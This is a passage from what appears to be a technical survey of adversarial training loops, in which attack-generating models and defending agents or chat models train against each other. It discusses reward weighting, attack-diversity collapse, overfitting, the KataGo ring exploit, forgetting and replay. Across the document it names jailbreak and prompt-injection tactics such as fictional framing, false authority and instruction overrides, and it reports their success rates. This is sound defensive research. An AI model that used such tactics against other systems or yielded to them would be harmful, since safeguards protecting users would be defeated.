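The agent can also become harder to train. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics tasks of increasing complexity. In the most complex setting, a regret-based method kept prioritizing levels with low learnability, while the agent's weights grew and its internal representations became less varied. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the agent predicted rewards improved results under three methods of choosing levels. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause of the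 decline, and their agents were not language models. Still, the experiment shows that changing the agent's training, and not only its scenarios, can help when progress stalls.

### Weighting scenarios by how much results vary

Wang and colleagues brought learnability into adversarial training for tool-using agents. Their rewards take more than two values, so they use the standard deviation of the agent's rewards instead of s(1 − s). For each scenario i in a set of five written from the same seed, the weight is

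wᵢ = 1 + λ(σᵢ − σ̄) / maxₖ |σₖ − σ̄|.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation across the eight rollouts, σ̄ is the average of the five standard deviations, and λ is 0.5. The weights therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.5. After the usual GRPO calculation, the training software multiplies both models' advantages by these weights.

In the worked example from the previous section, the generator's five rewards were −0.5, −2, −2, −1.5 and +1. Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 1.66, 0, 0, 0.87 and 1.00. The weights are then 1.50, 0.63, 0.63, 1.08 and 1.15. The most variable scenario counts for more than twice as much as each of the two that the agent always handles perfectly.

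The weighting reduces the generator's incentive to write hopeless scenarios but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent had scored −2 in all eight rollouts of the hardest scenario, perhaps because the task was impossible. The generator's reward for that scenario would be +2, and the scenario's weight would be 0.78. The weighting would cut the generator's advantage from 1.86 to 1.45, but the advantage for the most variable scenario would be only 0.30, so the generator would still learn mainly to write more hopeless scenarios.

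The researchers tested the weighting by removing it from one model or both. The table gives average percentages over three runs. Higher is better in every column except attack success, where lower is better. MSB is a benchmark of attacks through tools, and its joint score combines task performance with resistance to attack. ALFWorld tests planning in simulated households, and ToolHop asks questions that require several dependent tool calls.

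| Whose updates are weighted | Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success, MSB | Joint score, MSB | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.9 | 32.9 | 41.5 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| Generator only | 14.1 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| Agent only | 15.5 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Both | 17.8 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

Weighting only the generator's updates gave the lowest attack success on both safety benchmarks, but the agent's ALFWorld score fell to about 29%, slightly below the 30% it had before any of this training. A developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen this option and missed the decline on ordinary tasks. Weighting only the agent's updates also beat shared weighting on Agent-SafetyBench, but it had the highest attack success of the four on MSB.

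Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing the weights helps coordinate what the generator writes with what the agent learns, but the experiment does not test this directly. The standard deviation covers both safety and task completion, so a scenario that the agent always handles safely but only sometimes finishes can get a high weight. That may account for some of the gain in general ability. The ALFWorld gain over no weighting is about eight of its 109 tasks, while the eight-point gain on ToolHop comes from 995 questions. All the results are for one 8-billion-parameter agent.

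### When the generator is too weak

At the start of training, the agent may succeed every time because the generator cannot yet write a working attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both of their chat models start untrained, the defending model dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The generator cannot easily recover because every attack in its groups fails.

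Their tests against GPT-4.1 show how weak an untrained generator can be. With a single prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 16% of harmful objectives before training and 73% afterward. A 9-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from zero to 79%. Reasoning models often identify the task as adversarial and censor their output. Two models altered to remove their refusals still succeeded on only 14% and 23% of the objectives with a single prompt.

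Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the generator alone before joint training begins. They also reward it for prompts that are coherent and follow the assigned strategy, so it has something to learn from while successful attacks are still rare. They compared joint training with and without the generator's initial training, using three random seeds and 300 steps. The table gives the average attack success rate against the defending model, with the standard deviation across seeds.

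| Test set | With head start | Without head start |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 3.1% ± 2.2 |

All four averages are better with the head start, but three seeds are too few to show how large the benefit is, especially on WildJailbreak. The model's general knowledge and its tendency to answer harmless requests barely changed.

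A larger generator had a similar effect. Training against a 14-billion-parameter generator instead of a 7-billion-parameter one lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 32% to 21%. It also lowered the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered, from 96% to 89%.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming (2026)* describes a loop that starts with an untrained generator. Each round trains the generator twice, then trains the defending model only if at least four successful pairs are available. This avoids training the defending model on very little evidence, but it also means that the defending model never changes if the generator never finds a weakness.

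ARLAS first trains both models by imitation, so that they have some successes to build on when reinforcement learning begins. Larger models with 27 and 32 billion parameters play both roles in 10,000 web tasks, and each smaller model learns from the rollouts in which its own role achieved its goal. The published comparisons do not include a version without this stage, so its contribution is unknown.

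Wang and colleagues use supervised training before reinforcement learning only for the generator. After this supervised training alone, the generator made the original agent act unsafely in 56% of cases on 100 seeds held out from training.

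## Overfitting to the current opponent

Even with scenarios of the right difficulty, the agent and the generator can both overfit, meaning that they do well on the cases they trained on and badly on new ones. An agent trained against one generator may learn to recognize that generator's attacks by superficial features, such as an opening phrase it often uses, without learning to distrust instructions from outsiders in general. The generator may settle on the few attacks that beat the current agent and stop writing any others.

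A generator's narrow range of attacks and an agent's shallow defence reinforce each other. When a generator keeps to one kind of attack, the agent gets no practice against other kinds and can earn full reward with a shallow defence. If every malicious email in training opens with the same words, for example, the agent can score perfectly by ignoring emails that open that way. The generator can then win again by rewording the same attack, so it doesn't need a new strategy.

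An agent can score well in training even though it has overfitted to its current opponent. In the invented game with two attacks, an agent that only meets attack A should learn policy a, the best response to A. The attack success rate in training is then 10%. If the generator switches to attack B, the rate rises to 60%, whereas policy c would have kept it at 20%.

### The ring of stones in Go

The most thorough evidence about the agent's side comes from experiments with the board game Go from 2022 to 2024. KataGo was then the strongest open-source Go program and learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained an adversary network against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. In this report's terms, the adversary is the generator and KataGo is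 the agent.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. The researchers added a fixed rule against early passes, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the attack on the patched program, they got an adversary that lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with the program searching 4,096 positions per move. Amateurs can beat this adversary.

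In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network searched only 32 positions per move. But KataGo was still vulnerable to a variation of the trick. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of 400 games against a network searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring but with a slightly different setup.

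The defence did force the adversary to use more computation for each point of win rate than it had needed against undefended networks. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of computation.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) followed KataGo's defence for another year. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, but a further-trained adversary still won 65% of games against it. KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary to the training data, which cut the adversary's win rate to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games against the same network, again with a ring.

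They also ran a full loop of nine rounds. In each round, the defending network played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the updated defender. Across the nine rounds, training the defender to fix known weaknesses took 282 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), while training the adversary to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

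After the ninth round, the network lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. The table shows how it and the KataGo networks performed against adversaries they had not trained against.

| Network under attack | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
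| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | May 2023 adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | May 2023 adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 75% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
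| Network after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The ninth-round adversary had used about a quarter as much total computation as the network it beat. The defended network was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games at equal search to the undefended version it had started from.

Both kinds of overfitting are visible in these nine rounds. Each adversary started from the weights of the previous one, and all nine captured rings, varying only the ring's size, its place on the board and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick with the same easy answer, but the network's defence against one version often failed against the next. The adversary could therefore keep winning without developing a new kind of attack, and the network never trained against one.

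To remove this shared ancestry, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered the ring attack. It found a ring attack independently, using less than 5% of the defending network's computation. However, it seldom won once the network searched 4,096 positions per move, so the nine rounds had helped. Another adversary, trained from the same checkpoint against KataGo's December 2023 network, found a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

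The researchers also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. They trained a Go program based on a transformer, the design behind language models, and a ring adversary beat it in 78% of games. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never reach a position that all the copies misjudge.

A Go program should be easier to defend than a tool-using agent in one respect, since its adversary can only place a stone or pass, while a scenario generator can write any text. But an agent that can't judge an email can ask the user or leave the email alone, and a Go program has no equally safe move.

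### Shallow defences in language models

Language models show milder signs of the same fault. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter chat model on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play, in which the model also wrote the attacks. Both copies had the same extra training to preserve their conversational ability. The copy trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly safe in training, but it did worse than the self-play copy on some attacks from outside its training. On the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was 74% before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. On DAN, a set of attacks people have used on public chatbots, both methods reduced the rate to between 10% and 11%.

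Bullwinkel and colleagues got similarly uneven results after joint training with a 14-billion-parameter generator. The attack success rate fell from 24% to 2% on WildGuardTest but only from 39% to 24% on DAN. They suggest that their generator's narrow range of attacks may explain the weaker result. AdvGame, the system that learns from preference pairs, reduced the DAN rate to 10% with the same base model, so a model of this size can do better on DAN.

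They also considered this risk when choosing which checkpoint of the defending model to keep. Once the generator's reward levelled off, they judged that neither model was improving and that more training would mainly fit the defence more closely to the generator's few strategies.

### Why the generator narrows

A generator has no reason to vary its attacks if its opponent never changes. Suppose it uses strategy k with probability xₖ, and that strategy succeeds against the current agent with probability sₖ. Its average success rate is

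x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + xₙsₙ.

This weighted average can't exceed the largest sₖ, and the generator reaches that maximum by always using its best strategy. If a fictional framing works 80% of the time and a request for translation works 70% of the time, splitting evenly between them gives 75%, while using only fiction gives 80%. Mixing helps in rock-paper-scissors because the opponent can exploit a predictable player, which a frozen agent can't do.

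GRPO adds a second pressure because it only compares attacks that the generator has written. A strategy that the generator uses 1% of the time is missing from about 92% of groups of eight attacks. In those groups it is not reinforced, however well it might have worked, while the common strategies that succeed become more common. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the same explanation for why their generator almost always presented harmful requests as research for a thriller or crime novel.

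They tested two existing remedies, both of which try to preserve entropy. The entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v. It is zero when the model is certain what comes next and high when many tokens are about equally likely. During reinforcement learning it tends to fall.

The first remedy rewards entropy whenever its average falls below a set level. The researchers applied it only to the first five tokens of each attack, where the strategy usually takes shape. The reward was hard to tune. Entropy stayed moderate with a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it grew out of control and the attacks became incoherent. The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the two effects roughly cancel.

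Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three 14-billion-parameter generators for 200 steps, one without a remedy and one with each of the two remedies. Each generator then wrote eight attacks for every harmful objective in a test set. In the table of results, lower overlap in wording and greater distance in meaning indicate more varied attacks.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
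| Token entropy at the end of training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered attack success by about ten points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the variety was superficial. A documentary, a screenplay or a training course had replaced the novel, but every attack still put the harmful request inside an innocent fictional or professional project, and OPEFO did not change that strategy.

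The trouble is that entropy counts wordings as well as strategies. If every attack belongs to exactly one strategy, then

H(attack) = H(strategy) + H(wording within the strategy).

A generator that chooses evenly among 1,000 wordings of a single strategy has an entropy of about 6.9 nats, while one that chooses evenly between two strategies, with one wording for each, has an entropy of about 0.7. Training that rewards total entropy can therefore increase the variety of wordings while the generator still uses only one strategy.

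All three generators in this comparison trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. The researchers report the same tendency in joint training but give no comparable diversity measurements for it.

### Measuring diversity while both models learn

Chris Tava of Microsoft measured this effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The experiment paired a 14-billion-parameter generator, trained with GRPO and rewarded only for success, with a smaller chat model trained on preference pairs. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with 24 generator updates in total.

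After each generator update, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful objectives. A text-embedding model converted every attack into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks on objective b after u updates, the share of the original diversity that remains is

R(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where each sum runs over the objectives. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training.

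Tava defined a loss of diversity in advance. R and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attack success rate had to have risen by at least ten percentage points. The second condition excluded generators that had simply broken down. No run met both conditions at round 4 or round 8, and all three did at round 12. The success rates in the table are for the first attack on each objective, against the original version of the defending model.

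| Run | R, round 4 | R, round 8 | R, round 12 | R at round 12, adjusted for length | Attack success, start to round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% to 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% to 77% |

By the end, the generators had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread and become far more effective. But in two runs the spread first rose, reaching 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so a shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

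Part of the drop comes from attacks getting longer. By the last update, the average attack was between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length, and longer attacks tend to be closer together in the embedding even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. The confidence intervals for these adjusted figures exclude zero loss but include losses smaller than 25%, so the evidence for some narrowing is stronger than the evidence for a loss of a quarter or more. The adjustment is rough because most of the later attacks in two of the runs were in the longest group, which has no upper limit.

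The kinds of attack also changed. Hypothetical and fictional framings, which also became dominant in the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. After the last update, this family made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families each made up 17% to 30%. The third run had lost as much spread as the first, so a fall in R does not necessarily mean that one strategy has become dominant.

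Tava stopped the experiment early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs were already below the threshold at update 22. Stopping at such a point makes the final figures look more certain than they are, and the test sets held back for a final check went unused. No run used a frozen defending model, so the experiment can't show whether the defending model's learning slowed the generator's narrowing, sped it up or made no difference.

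### Fixed and learning opponents

Liu and colleagues trained one generator against a fixed chat model and another by self-play, a comparison that Tava's experiment lacks. They then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86% of the attacks against the fixed model, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 against the fixed model and 4.6 in self-play.

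Some of the narrowing against the fixed model came from attacks drifting away from their assigned subjects. The generator was supposed to rewrite each given request as an attack, but it kept producing attacks about disinformation campaigns, whatever the request was about. A stricter check on its output might have prevented this even with a fixed opponent.

A learning opponent alone was also not enough to make the attacks diverse. In the main version of self-play, the model reasons privately before it writes an attack or a reply. When the researchers removed this step, self-play produced less diverse attacks than any other method, including the generator with the fixed opponent.

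Wallace and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the development of GPT-Red. Generators trained alone against a fixed agent did well against that agent but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. Training with a single learning agent also often ended in collapse, so OpenAI moved to training with many agents at once. The company has not published figures for either observation.

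These results conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare a generator facing a learning opponent with one facing a fixed opponent, while Tava compares a generator before and after training. A learning opponent can slow the loss of diversity without preventing it, which would fit both of these results and OpenAI's.

The studies also measure different things. Tava and Bullwinkel's team looked at several attacks on the same objective, while Liu's team looked at attacks built from many different requests. A generator that mostly uses one approach for each objective would look narrow by the first method but could look varied by the second.

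Another likely factor is how fast the opponent learns. In the self-play of Liu and colleagues, attack success fell as the defending model improved, so old attacks stopped earning reward and the generator had to find others. In Tava's runs, the generator's success rate against the current defending model rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. The defending model learned from at most 96 pairs of responses per round and never caught up with the generator. A generator that can keep winning with the same attacks is under little more pressure to change them than it would be against a frozen model.

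None of the four studies tests this by varying how much the defending model learns between generator updates. The learning algorithms also differ. Liu's team used REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across a whole batch instead of within small groups. Their generator could also win by getting the model to refuse a harmless request. Repeating Tava's experiment with a frozen defending model, and Liu's with GRPO, would separate some of these explanations. Another useful experiment would compare two equally strong generators, one narrow and one varied, to see which produces the more robust agent. Researchers often assume that the varied one would, but these studies change the generator's strength or its opponent along with its variety.

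### Rewarding new strategies

If rewarding only success favours repetition, the obvious remedy is to reward novelty too. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose an extra reward for strategies that differ from those in earlier rollouts or in the same group, but they have not tested it. The idea predates joint training of this kind. As Tava notes, 2024 work on curiosity-driven red-teaming gave a generator a novelty objective, and Alex Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts.

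A simple version would split the reward for success among the successful attacks in a group that use the same strategy. Suppose six of eight attacks succeed with a fictional framing, one succeeds with a false claim of authority, and one fails.

| Attack | Reward for success only | Advantage | Shared reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six fictional framings | 1 | +0.38 | 1/6 | −0.29 |
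| False claim of authority | 1 | +0.38 | 1 | +2.60 |
| Failed attack | 0 | −2.65 | 0 | −0.87 |

Under the ordinary reward, GRPO reinforces all seven successes equally, and since six are fiction, the generator moves further toward fiction. The shared reward strongly reinforces the unusual attack and makes the common ones less likely. A failed attack gets no reward however original it is, so the generator isn't rewarded for novel nonsense. But the method also discourages attacks that work, so it could weaken the generator while the agent still needs practice against fiction.

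It also needs a way to tell strategies apart, and the generator will learn to exploit any weakness in that method. Distance between embeddings is easy to compute, but in the test of entropy remedies it rose from 0.30 to 0.34 while the underlying approach stayed the same. In Tava's data, the shortest third of attacks before training were further apart than the longest third, which suggests that a generator could earn a distance reward partly by writing less. A language model that labels strategies might be harder to exploit in these ways, but it would be another model that the generator could learn to fool.

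Developers could also assign strategies directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, each specifying a different approach, to keep strategies in use that the generator would otherwise drop. They also suggest adding attacks from outside sources to the defending model's training, which would address the agent's overfitting even if the generator still produced a narrow range of attacks. A cruder method, used in the Go experiments, is to restart the generator from an early checkpoint, before it has settled on a favourite strategy. Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack this way in one case and another ring in the other.

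The effect of a novelty reward also depends on which attacks it uses for comparison. Comparing each attack with the rest of its group encourages variety at any one moment. If the reward instead compares each attack with everything the generator has written before, it encourages a search for new ideas but discourages the generator from reusing old attacks, even those the agent can no longer defend against.

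## Forgetting earlier fixes

An agent can also lose a defence that once worked, because training on new failures changes many of the same weights that hold the old fixes. Suppose one round teaches the agent to ignore false claims of authority in emails, and every failure in the next round involves an instruction hidden in a document. Training on those failures could make the agent start trusting false authority again, since nothing in the new data penalizes it for doing so.

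A simplified calculation shows when this does harm. Let g_old be the direction in which changing the weights most quickly lowers the failure rate on the old scenarios, and let g_new be the same for the new ones. A small step of size η along g_new changes the old failure rate by about

−η (g_old · g_new).

The dot product is positive when the two directions point broadly the same way, as they might if both sets of scenarios teach the agent to distrust outside text. Training on the new failures then also helps with the old ones. When the directions conflict, the product is negative and the old failures gradually return.

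The loop tends to remove old attacks from the data, since training stops reinforcing an attack once it no longer earns the generator a reward. In a controlled run, Wallace and colleagues saw their generator find a strategy, lose its advantage as the agent learned to resist, and move on to another. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early in training, while text imitating the agent's own reasoning appeared only later. If the agent's defence against the early attack has decayed by then, the generator can earn rewards by returning to that attack, which is one way a loop can start to cycle.

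### Forgetting, overfitting and switching

When an old attack works again, the agent may have forgotten its defence, or the defence may never have covered more than the exact attacks in training. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the Go network of Tseng and colleagues still beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against but lost to new ones, so it had overfitted without forgetting. To tell which happened, developers can write new variations of the old attack and try them on the checkpoint saved just after the fix. If that checkpoint fails, the defence never generalized, but if it resists them and the current agent does not, the agent has forgotten the defence.

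The agent may also have switched policies for a good reason. In the invented game with two attacks, policy b is the best response once the generator uses only attack B, even though it gives up the defence against A. Training has worked as intended, but against too narrow an opponent. A short period of training on both attacks can help to distinguish this case from forgetting. If the agent regains the old defence and keeps the new one, the two were compatible and the agent had forgotten the first. If each improvement against one attack weakens the defence against the other, the agent faces a trade-off, and developers have to decide how much weight to give each attack.

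### Reading a cross-play table

Developers can check for forgetting by saving both models after every round and running every saved generator against every saved agent, which produces a cross-play table. In this invented example, each round trains the generator against the latest agent, then the agent against that generator. The cells give attack success rates.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
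| Generator 1 | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Generator 2 | 55% | 20% | 15% |
| Generator 3 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Each row holds the generator fixed to show whether the agent is improving, and each column holds the agent fixed to show whether the generator is. *DARWIN* (2026), a loop between an attacker of chat models and a protective guard model, makes both comparisons across seven saved versions of each side.

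The top row shows a regression, with Generator 1's success rate rising from 10% against Agent 2 to 35% against Agent 3. A simple measure of forgetting is the generator's current success rate minus its lowest rate against any earlier agent, which gives 25 points here.

Two common summaries would miss this forgetting. The diagonal, which compares each agent with the generator it has just trained against, stays at 20%, and the average improves with each new agent, from 45% to 27% to 23%. The last column also shows that the oldest generator is the most dangerous for the newest agent, so Generator 3 is not using an effective attack.

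### Tables from real training loops

Wang and colleagues made a table of this kind for *AgentSafeEvo*. Each saved generator wrote tasks from the same 100 held-out seeds, and every saved agent attempted the same tasks. Against the original agent, attack success was 55.81% for the generator at the start of joint training and 92.59% for the final generator. The final generator's success rate dropped to 49.82% against the final agent.

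Both models changed a great deal, but the rate of unsafe behavior fell only six points, from 55.81% for the starting agent and generator to 49.82% for the final pair. Later agents did better against every saved generator, so there was no sign of forgetting at this level of detail. One possible reason is that the seeds specify the harmful intent of each task, which prevents the generator from dropping a subject altogether.

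The generator also improved against models outside the loop. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

The table from Wallace and colleagues mainly tests whether the generator forgets. They ran saved generators against earlier and later agents on tasks with conflicting instructions, and found that later generators were almost always better at breaking every saved agent. The generator therefore lost little or no strength against old opponents. It may still have stopped writing some of its early attacks, but the results would not show this if a newer attack worked on every agent.

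They also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on versions of GPT that had not taken part in it. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. So the later models are more robust overall, but they could still have lost particular defences without it showing in the overall rate.

*FORK* (2026) describes a loop with a likely regression. The loop pairs an attacker with a guardrail, a safety component that can be added to or removed from a system. The researchers updated each side four times and ran every attacker against every guardrail on 65 training scenarios, with five attempts per scenario. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after one guardrail update and 32.7% after two.

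The individual results vary more. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guardrail trained just after it. Against the next guardrail, it was the strongest of the four attackers, so it must have scored at least the 39.1% that the last attacker did. The new guardrail therefore did worse against this older attacker by at least about eight points, or five scenarios. The third attacker also gained slightly, from 35.9% to 37.5%, or about one scenario. With so few scenarios, chance could explain part of either change.

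### What a table can miss

Small samples are a common weakness. If the true attack success rate is 20%, a test on 100 independent scenarios has a standard error of four percentage points. Two agents tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Giving every agent the same scenarios, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the comparison more precise.

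A cell can also hide the loss of a defence against a rare attack. If a generator uses one strategy in 2% of its scenarios, an agent could lose its whole defence against that strategy and the cell would rise by at most two percentage points. Separate results for each strategy would help. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* uses software to label each successful attack with the closest of seven short strategy descriptions, or "Other" if none is close enough. Similar labels could divide each cell by strategy, although the rarest strategies would need many more scenarios.

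The table covers only attacks that a saved generator writes. An agent could lose a defence it learned in training before the loop began without any cell changing. *DARWIN* therefore includes a separate test on attack families that the researchers kept out of training.

Usefulness needs a separate table because attack success rates don't measure over-refusal. With the guardrails in *FORK*, 81.5% to 85.6% of ordinary tasks succeeded when no attacker was present, so the improvement did not come from blocking more ordinary tasks.

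### What to store

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier scenarios or failures into later training. If a share f of each batch comes from the old scenarios, the change in the old failure rate becomes about

−η [(1 − f)(g_old · g_new) + f |g_old|²].

The second term always pushes the old failure rate down. If the two directions are equally long and conflict slightly, with a cosine of −0.1 between them, replaying old scenarios in 9% of the batch is enough to cancel the harm, and a stronger conflict requires a larger share.

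Developers can store the scenario, the failed rollout or the generator that produced the scenario. A stored scenario lets the current agent try again, so the update applies to what the agent does now. Rerunning the scenario requires the tools and data to be in their original state, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than on a live website. A stored scenario can also become outdated when developers change the agent's tools or the rules about what it may do.

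A stored rollout contains actions that an older agent chose, which can make it a poor basis for GRPO. The clipping rule removes a bad action from the update if the agent has already become much less likely to repeat it, but does not limit the action's effect if the agent has become much more likely to repeat it, so one old rollout can distort the whole update. Failed rollouts are easier to reuse as the worse half of a preference pair. A saved generator can also write new variations on its old attacks (see the section on fictitious play).

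Replay under GRPO can repair a fix that has started to fail, but it does not reinforce one that still works, because a scenario the agent always handles perfectly produces no update. Supervised replay can also reinforce a working fix, because it keeps making the correct response more likely. With either method, an agent that sees the same text many times may learn to recognize that text, so success on replayed scenarios is weak evidence that the defence still generalizes.

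### Choosing which failures to replay

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, a different team from the one behind *AgentSafeEvo*, use a pool of stored failures in a system called Safety Self-Play. One chat model, without tools, plays both sides. A judge scores each answer from 1 for a safe reply to 5 for a fully harmful one, and the reward for defending is

r = (5 − score) / 4.

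The software stores an attack when r is below 0.5, which means a score of 4 or 5. It also stores harmful requests for which the model failed to write a good attack, so that the attacking side can practise too. It then chooses the stored items with the highest priority,

(1 − r) + c √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of times training has replayed the item, N is the number of items in the pool, and c is √2. The first term favours severe failures, and the second favours items that training has seldom revisited.

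With these settings, the second term matters more at first. Every stored attack has a reward of 0 or 0.25, so the first term is either 1 or 0.75. In a pool of 80 items, the second term is 2.96 for an attack that training has never replayed and 2.09 for one it has replayed once. Training therefore replays a new, milder failure before a severe one that it has already replayed.

After each replay, the judge scores the model's new answer and the software updates the item's stored reward, which keeps the scores of replayed items current. If the reward is at least 0.5, the software deletes the item. The pool levelled off at about 80 items for each side around step 75, and few of the early attacks remained by the end of training.

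Deleting solved attacks saves computation, but the model then stops training on them. If it later forgets a fix, the attack returns to training only if the generator happens to write something similar. The pool is therefore better suited to finishing incomplete fixes than to protecting complete ones. The threshold for treating an attack as solved is also lenient. An answer with a score of 3 earns exactly 0.5, which the software counts as solved, although the researchers' own tests count the same score as a successful attack. A simple improvement would be to retest some deleted attacks from time to time and restore any that work again.

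The researchers also trained versions without replay and versions that replay randomly chosen stored items. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six attack methods.

| Original model | Before training | Self-play without replay | Random replay | Priority replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
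| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |

Self-play accounts for most of the improvement in all four models. Replay removes another one to three points, and for Mistral the choice between random and priority sampling hardly matters. The gains from replay may not come from reduced forgetting, because replay also adds examples to each batch and concentrates them on difficult cases.

Wang and colleagues offer their reward curves as more direct evidence. Without the pool, the attack and defence rewards mirrored each other and fluctuated around 0.5, which they attribute to repeated forgetting. But under their scoring rule, the two rewards for any exchange add up to 1, so the curves would mirror each other even if the model forgot nothing. A cross-play table would have been a better test of the explanation.

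### How much replay is enough

Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, keep every attack and give old ones a fixed share of training. Their system, ARC, protects industrial plants. A reinforcement learning agent searches a simulated plant for ways to disrupt it unnoticed, and three anomaly detectors learn to recognize the resulting sensor readings. Each training batch has four parts:

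- 50% normal operation
- 20% newly discovered attacks
- 10% slightly altered versions of the new attacks
- 20% attacks chosen at random from all earlier rounds

The large share of normal data discourages false alarms, much as harmless tasks discourage over-refusal in an agent. Old attacks make up a constant share of each batch, but their number keeps growing. If each round adds the same number, each earlier round supplies 2% of the batch after ten rounds and 0.2% after a hundred. A rare but serious attack could almost disappear from training even though the system never deletes it.

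Replay is also simpler for ARC than it would be for an agent. A recorded set of sensor readings remains a valid example of an attack as long as the plant stays the same, whereas an agent's choices change what happens next in a scenario.

Adversarial training raised the detectors' F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.65 to 0.89 on a stealthy attack found by the search. Malikussaid and Sutiyo did not test a version without replay, so the result is not evidence for the 20% share in particular.

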